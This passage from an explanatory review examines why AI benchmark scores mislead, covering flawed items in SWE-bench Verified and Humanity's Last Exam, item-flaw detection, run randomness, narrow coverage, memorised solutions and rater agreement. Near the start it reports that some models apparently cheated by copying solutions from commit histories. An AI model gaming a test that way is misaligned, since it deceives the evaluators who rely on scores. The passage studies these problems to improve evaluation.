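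Models evidently passed many of the broken items. By the engineers' verdicts, a model that solved every sound item and no broken ones would score 65.9%. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 items, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 items, the engineers' most common label was low-coverage tests, which explains some of these passes. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 items whose main problem should have made them harder. Some of the engineers' verdicts may be wrong, or the model may have guessed the hidden requirements, memorized the solutions, or cheated. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

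### Chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, and reviewers with graduate degrees checked them in two rounds. In 2025, the research lab FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

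The benchmark's builders gave lower figures in *Nature*. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe two audits they ran before release. In each, students from leading American universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions. The students discussed any error they flagged with the organisers and the question's author until everyone agreed. After the second audit, the builders estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the whole public set, or about 385 questions.

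A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The builders say this would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. The rule for combining experts' opinions could therefore account for about 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two reviews.

The builders argue that a single dissenting expert is often wrong about such specialised questions. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper. This is a good reason not to count every objection as an error, but their method could miss real errors. Question authors had reason to defend their questions, since contributors could win up to $5,000 and become co-authors of the paper. Reporting only the final consensus also hides how many experts had doubts at first.

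They also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. These answers may be right, but other experts can't confirm them, so the benchmark depends on trusting the contributor. Finally, they argue that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a source that would support an open-ended answer. That can explain only some of the disputes, because 24% of the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice.

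The builders' selection method probably made errors more common. They accepted questions only if leading AI models failed them, and a question with a wrong reference answer will nearly always pass that test. The builders recorded more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 of these, which went to human review. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and the models failed all of those, questions with wrong answers would make up 16% of those the reviewers received. The reviewers didn't have to verify each solution, so they could easily miss them. After release, the builders offered rewards for reports of errors, and they plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

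In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by in-house experts. They approved 668 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. One repaired chemistry question, about a complex of proteins and lipids, had given molecular masses that didn't add up.

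These totals don't mean that 73% of the questions were wrong, because the uncertain questions may be fine and some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The models' scores give an estimate of the share of questions with a changed prompt or answer. GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose by 9.95 points overall, and by 38.04 points on those with a changed prompt or answer. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text-only questions (9.95/38.04). Most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share.

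Zhai and colleagues also give results by subject, but only for questions that failed their first check. In that group, 38.2% of the biology and medicine questions had a wrong answer. This can't be compared directly with FutureHouse's 29% or the builders' 18%, which aren't limited to questions that failed a check. If biology and medicine questions failed the first check as often as the rest, about 28% of all questions in those subjects would have wrong answers, close to FutureHouse's figure. But the subjects differed a lot in other ways, so that assumption may not hold.

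Some of the repairs are debatable. In one computer science question, an AI model drafts text and a second model decides how much of it to accept. The question uses the same model for both jobs and asks what share of the draft it should accept. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because the hardware performs the two calculations differently and the results differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer who runs such systems might prefer the original.

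After the repairs, the scores of all seven models in the main comparison rose by about 8 to 12 points. Part of this rise may have come from using AI models to help check and repair the answers. When an expert accepts a correction that one model suggested, other models are more likely to match it. The repairs didn't reverse the order of any two models, so the flaws had affected the scores much more than the ranking.

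## From sound items to a measure of capability

Even if OpenAI had repaired every flawed item in SWE-bench Verified and a new group of experts had agreed that all 500 were sound, a model's score would only show what share of those items it passed on one occasion. Companies and researchers usually want to know something broader, such as how good the model is at software engineering. That conclusion requires four more kinds of evidence, and ratings of item quality supply very little of it.

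| What has to be true | Evidence needed | What ratings of item quality add |
|---|---|---|
| The score repeats | Several runs, and a margin of error for the choice of items | Nothing |
| The items cover the ability | A definition of the ability, and a comparison of the items with it | Some help, if raters also record each item's type and difficulty |
| The model has not seen the answers | Tests for memorised solutions, or new and private items | Nothing |
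| The score predicts performance elsewhere | Results from work outside the benchmark | Nothing directly |

*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) surveys the known problems with benchmarks and sorts them in a similar way. Poor labels are only one of three problems it lists under internal validity, which is about whether a score has the cause people assume. The other two are superficial patterns that a model can exploit and training on the test itself. The paper also lists problems with statistics, generalising to other settings, and the choice of task.

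### Why the same flaws matter more as models improve

Item quality itself needs more attention over time, because a flaw rate that hardly matters for a weak model can dominate the results of a strong one. Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 items are unsolvable and no model ever passes them:

| Score | Failures | Share of failures on unsolvable items | Failure rate on the 475 sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
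| 50% | 250 | 10% | 47.4% |
| 80% | 100 | 25% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 50 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 94% | 30 | 83% | 1.1% |

A researcher who studies the first model's failures will mostly learn about the model. With a model that scores 90%, the researcher will spend half that effort on broken items. The broken items also make progress look smaller than it is. When a score rises from 90% to 94%, failures fall by 40%, from 50 to 30, but the model's real mistakes fall by 80%, from 25 to 5.

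Low-coverage tests have the opposite effect. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong solutions adds 5 percentage points to the score of a model that truly solves half the items, but only 1 point to the score of a model that solves 90%, because the stronger model submits fewer wrong solutions.

Flaws can also change the ranking when models score near the top of the scale. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where about 5% of the questions are invalid. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom before another team revised the benchmark, and second from top afterwards. When the leading models make few real mistakes, their order depends heavily on how they happen to answer flawed questions. The repairs to Humanity's Last Exam did not change the order of the models, but those models were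 still far from a perfect score.

### Finding flawed items from models' answers

Truong and colleagues look for bad items without reading them first. Their method starts from the usual practice of summing up a model with one average score. If that score really captures everything about the model's ability, they show, the answers must follow the Rasch model, which exam boards also use to correct for strict markers. In its simplest form:

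log-odds of passing an item = ability of the model − difficulty of the item

A stronger model is then more likely than a weaker one to pass any given item, so across many models the results on any two items can't be negatively correlated. If an item's results are negatively correlated with the rest, because weak models pass it and strong ones fail, the item is probably flawed. Truong and colleagues calculate each item's average correlation with all the others and send the most suspicious items to experts.

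They tried this on nine benchmarks, with 50 suspicious items from each. On the benchmark where it worked best, experts confirmed that 84% of those items were flawed. One GSM8K question asks for a total in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although prices in the question have two decimal places. In a safety benchmark, one prompt uses "bird" as slang for a woman, and models scored higher if they misunderstood it and wrote about actual birds.

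The method can't detect a flawed item if every model fails it or every model passes it, because the results don't vary and there is nothing to correlate. It therefore misses impossible items and items whose tests are so weak that every model passes. OpenAI's audits were strongest at finding these flaws. Builders still need to inspect the items that all models fail and a sample of those that all models pass.

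A sound item can also look suspicious if it requires a skill that generally strong models lack. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that negative correlations can arise when a benchmark measures several abilities. They found that the method works better with more models and more varied ones, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Running that many agents on a coding benchmark would be expensive, though a public leaderboard may already have the results.

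### Whether the score repeats

Even with perfect items, a model's score on a benchmark can vary noticeably between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds and two settings for randomness. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

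Models still gave different answers to the same item with the randomness setting at zero, which should make a model choose its most likely next word every time. Small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic and groups requests still lead to different words. Two attempts at an item often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then led to different solutions. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the items on an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

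A company that reports a two-point improvement from single runs may therefore be reporting chance variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a true difference of two points takes about nine runs, and a difference of one point about 36 (summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026).

Running a model more times doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. DeepSWE-preview's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 items were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the choice of items would add about as much uncertainty again. Even after a thousand runs, the score would still have a margin of error of about three points as an estimate for the wider pool. The true margin is probably larger, because the items come from only 12 projects.

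A model's score also depends on the scaffold and on which items are run. Brand and Denain measured 33% for one DeepSeek model with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives scores on the 484 of the 500 items that work on Epoch's own computers. If a model passes 400 of the 500 items and fails all 16 of the excluded ones, excluding them raises its score from 80% to 82.6%.

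Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review's percentages are approximate because reviewers did not always code a paper the same way. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa that treats every answer as equally likely by chance.

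### What the items cover and what filtering removes

Someone has to define an ability before anyone can check that the items cover it. Bean and colleagues found a definition in 78.2% of the papers, but judged nearly half of those definitions contested. They also found that at least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever material was easy to get. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators have numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so they are a poor guide to how a model handles harder numbers.

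SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow part of software engineering. Brand and Denain report that nearly half its items come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% come from five projects. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They cite an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the items as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Only 45 items are estimated to take more than an hour, so a model that solved none of them but all the others would score 91%.

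Expert screening made this narrowness worse. OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could, but only 45 of the roughly 377 in its rated sample passed, or about 12%, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Many of the removals were probably justified, since a longer task involves more decisions that the prompt may leave unspecified while the tests accept only one arbitrary choice. But the approved set contains very little evidence about long tasks, even though raters agreed that developers do them.

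Brand and Denain call the result a "somewhat biased subset of real-world coding", because working engineers often get vague requests. Part of an engineer's skill is noticing that a request has two readings, then either finding out which one the user meant or choosing a sensible default and explaining it. A benchmark without vague prompts can't measure any of this.

The original SWE-bench couldn't properly measure how well a model handles vague requests either. The model couldn't ask questions, and the tests accepted only the interpretation that the maintainers had eventually chosen, as in scikit-learn-14520, the item about the ignored `copy` argument. Such items weren't fair tests of this skill, so OpenAI was right to remove them. Measuring it would require items that let the model ask questions and a grader that accepts any reasonable interpretation. Until there are results from such items,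 a high score on the filtered set supports only a claim about clearly described tasks.

### Whether the model has seen the answers

SWE-bench takes its items from public code, and in 2026 OpenAI published evidence that some of the solutions had been in models' training data. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 almost impossible items. One was django-14725, whose tests require the unmentioned `edit_only` parameter. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and a prediction that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

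The model may have gained that knowledge from Django's release notes, without seeing the benchmark. The knowledge still gave it an advantage unrelated to solving the problem as described.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item. GPT-5 had the item's prompt, solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much specific information the other model produced. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

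The three published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only an item's identification number. It produced details of the task description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames. This is very hard to explain without exposure to the item or its source.
- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. The hint gives away much of the fix, but the model also knew that the developers had added the same check for a missing password.
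- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the Astropy project word for word. The fix deleted that comment, so it was already in the old codebase. The quotation shows that the model had memorised Astropy's code, but is weaker evidence that it had seen the solution.

OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions. It doesn't report how many items showed strong signs of exposure, or how many points exposure adds to a score. The points GPT-5.2 gained from the near-impossible items are only a rough guide to that effect, because some of those passes may have been good guesses, and exposure may have helped on ordinary items too.

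Ratings of item quality could not have revealed this exposure, because it depends on the model's training data. An item that all three raters approved can be a fair test of a model trained before the solution became public and useless for one trained afterwards, even though its prompt and tests have not changed.

A narrow test normally lowers every model's score, but a model that remembers the required function name from earlier exposure to the item will pass. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 475 sound items in the earlier example, and the second has also memorised solutions to 20 of the 25 unsolvable ones. The first will score 80% and the second 84%, although they are equally skilled.

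Bean and colleagues recommend testing for exposure when a benchmark is created and keeping some items private. Comparing a model's scores on old and new items can also help, but only if the two sets are equally hard. Brand and Denain mention that, on a related benchmark, a model did better on issues from after its training data ended, which is the opposite of what exposure would cause. However, the sample was small, and the newer issues may have been easier. Expert ratings of difficulty would help match the two sets.

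Bean and colleagues note that models can become specialised to a test even if its answers stay private, because developers keep the training methods that raise scores on popular benchmarks. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. Writing tasks privately reduces their exposure, but human grading makes every score depend on the reviewers' judgement, so agreement between them becomes part of the measurement.

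### Whether the score predicts anything outside the test

Cleaning up a benchmark is worthwhile for fair marking, but it may not make the score a better predictor of performance on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this with four popular benchmarks of common sense and a revised version of each. They ran 23 models on all eight benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should draw on the same abilities, such as understanding indirect requests or recognising that a character holds a false belief.

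Three of the four revised benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of the pronoun benchmark WinoGrande. WinoGrande's ranking correlated at 0.88 with the ranking on false beliefs, but WinoWhat's correlated at only 0.35. None of the four revisions predicted results on the other tasks reliably better than its original did. Across all the comparisons, a model's rank differed by an average of six places between a common-sense benchmark and another task.

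The study is a weak test of whether expert checking helps. Two of the revisions removed questions, while the other two made a different kind of repair by rewording them. Some of the outside tasks were also small, with as few as 31 items, so their results were noisy and hard for any benchmark to predict. The outside tasks were also tests themselves and bore little resemblance to people's daily work. Still, the results do not support the assumption that better items automatically produce a more useful score.

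The evidence for coding is more direct. METR found that maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark, METR had also found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down. These results show that a 50% score doesn't mean a model can do half of a maintainer's work, though METR stresses that the benchmark is still useful for comparing models.

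Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for a similar ability. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* for using many benchmarks together. People care whether a system can do mathematics, and combining several imperfect tests should give a better estimate of that than any single test.

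The statistical methods psychologists use to estimate ability from several tests can go wrong with AI. Larger AI models do better at almost everything, so the main "ability" these methods extract may be little more than a model's size. Kearns's thesis accounts for size separately, and its estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than an existing method did. But combining tests cancels only independent errors. If a model has seen the answers to all the tests, or the tests all use clear, short questions with one right answer, the combined estimate will have the same bias as the individual tests.

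### What agreement contributes, and when disagreement is useful

The other steps depend on expert agreement. If two competent engineers can't apply "unfair test" consistently, a claim that 16% of a benchmark's items are unfair may reflect the judgement of the engineers who made it more than the benchmark, and nobody could check it by repeating the review. The same is true of descriptions of what the items cover and how hard they are, which also rest on people's judgements. When raters agree, other researchers have a definite claim to test, and they may find that all the raters were wrong.

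Builders shouldn't always try to raise agreement. Low agreement can reflect real ambiguity rather than poor work, as James notes, crediting Plank (2022). Oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement by forcing a single answer onto cases that have several.

Disagreement about a benchmark prompt can itself be a finding. If three careful developers read the same issue and disagree about what the user wants, the prompt is ambiguous, and models will probably interpret it differently too. Training the developers until they all choose the same reading would raise the agreement figure and hide the ambiguity. This doesn't apply to questions of fact, such as whether a test imports a function that the prompt never names.

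Builders who attribute low agreement to ambiguity should therefore offer evidence. Besides publishing the raters' reasons, they could ask the same raters to rate some items again a month later. If each rater repeats their answers but the raters still disagree with one another, they probably hold different standards. If their own answers change, the ratings are noisy.

Stable rankings don't show whether the individual judgements are sound. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts each compared pairs of answers from six AI models. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, as did the two experts. Even on these relatively easy cases, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet their ratings put the six models in the same order.

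The models stayed in the same order partly because there were so few of them. Switching between the groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, less than most of the gaps between neighbouring models. When Jha resampled the items, at least one model still changed places 28% of the time. Jha estimates that this would happen 86% of the time with ten models and over 99.9% of the time with twenty, if the models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates. Those estimates also assume that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, which is hard to verify with six models.

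Jha's raters judged which answer they preferred, not whether a benchmark item was sound, so the percentages don't carry over, but the same arithmetic applies. Two groups of experts could approve quite different sets of items and still produce the same short leaderboard, because many of their differences would average out. That is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which of six models is best. But a change of experts can still move every model's score without changing the ranking, which is a problem for a company that uses the score itself to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench.
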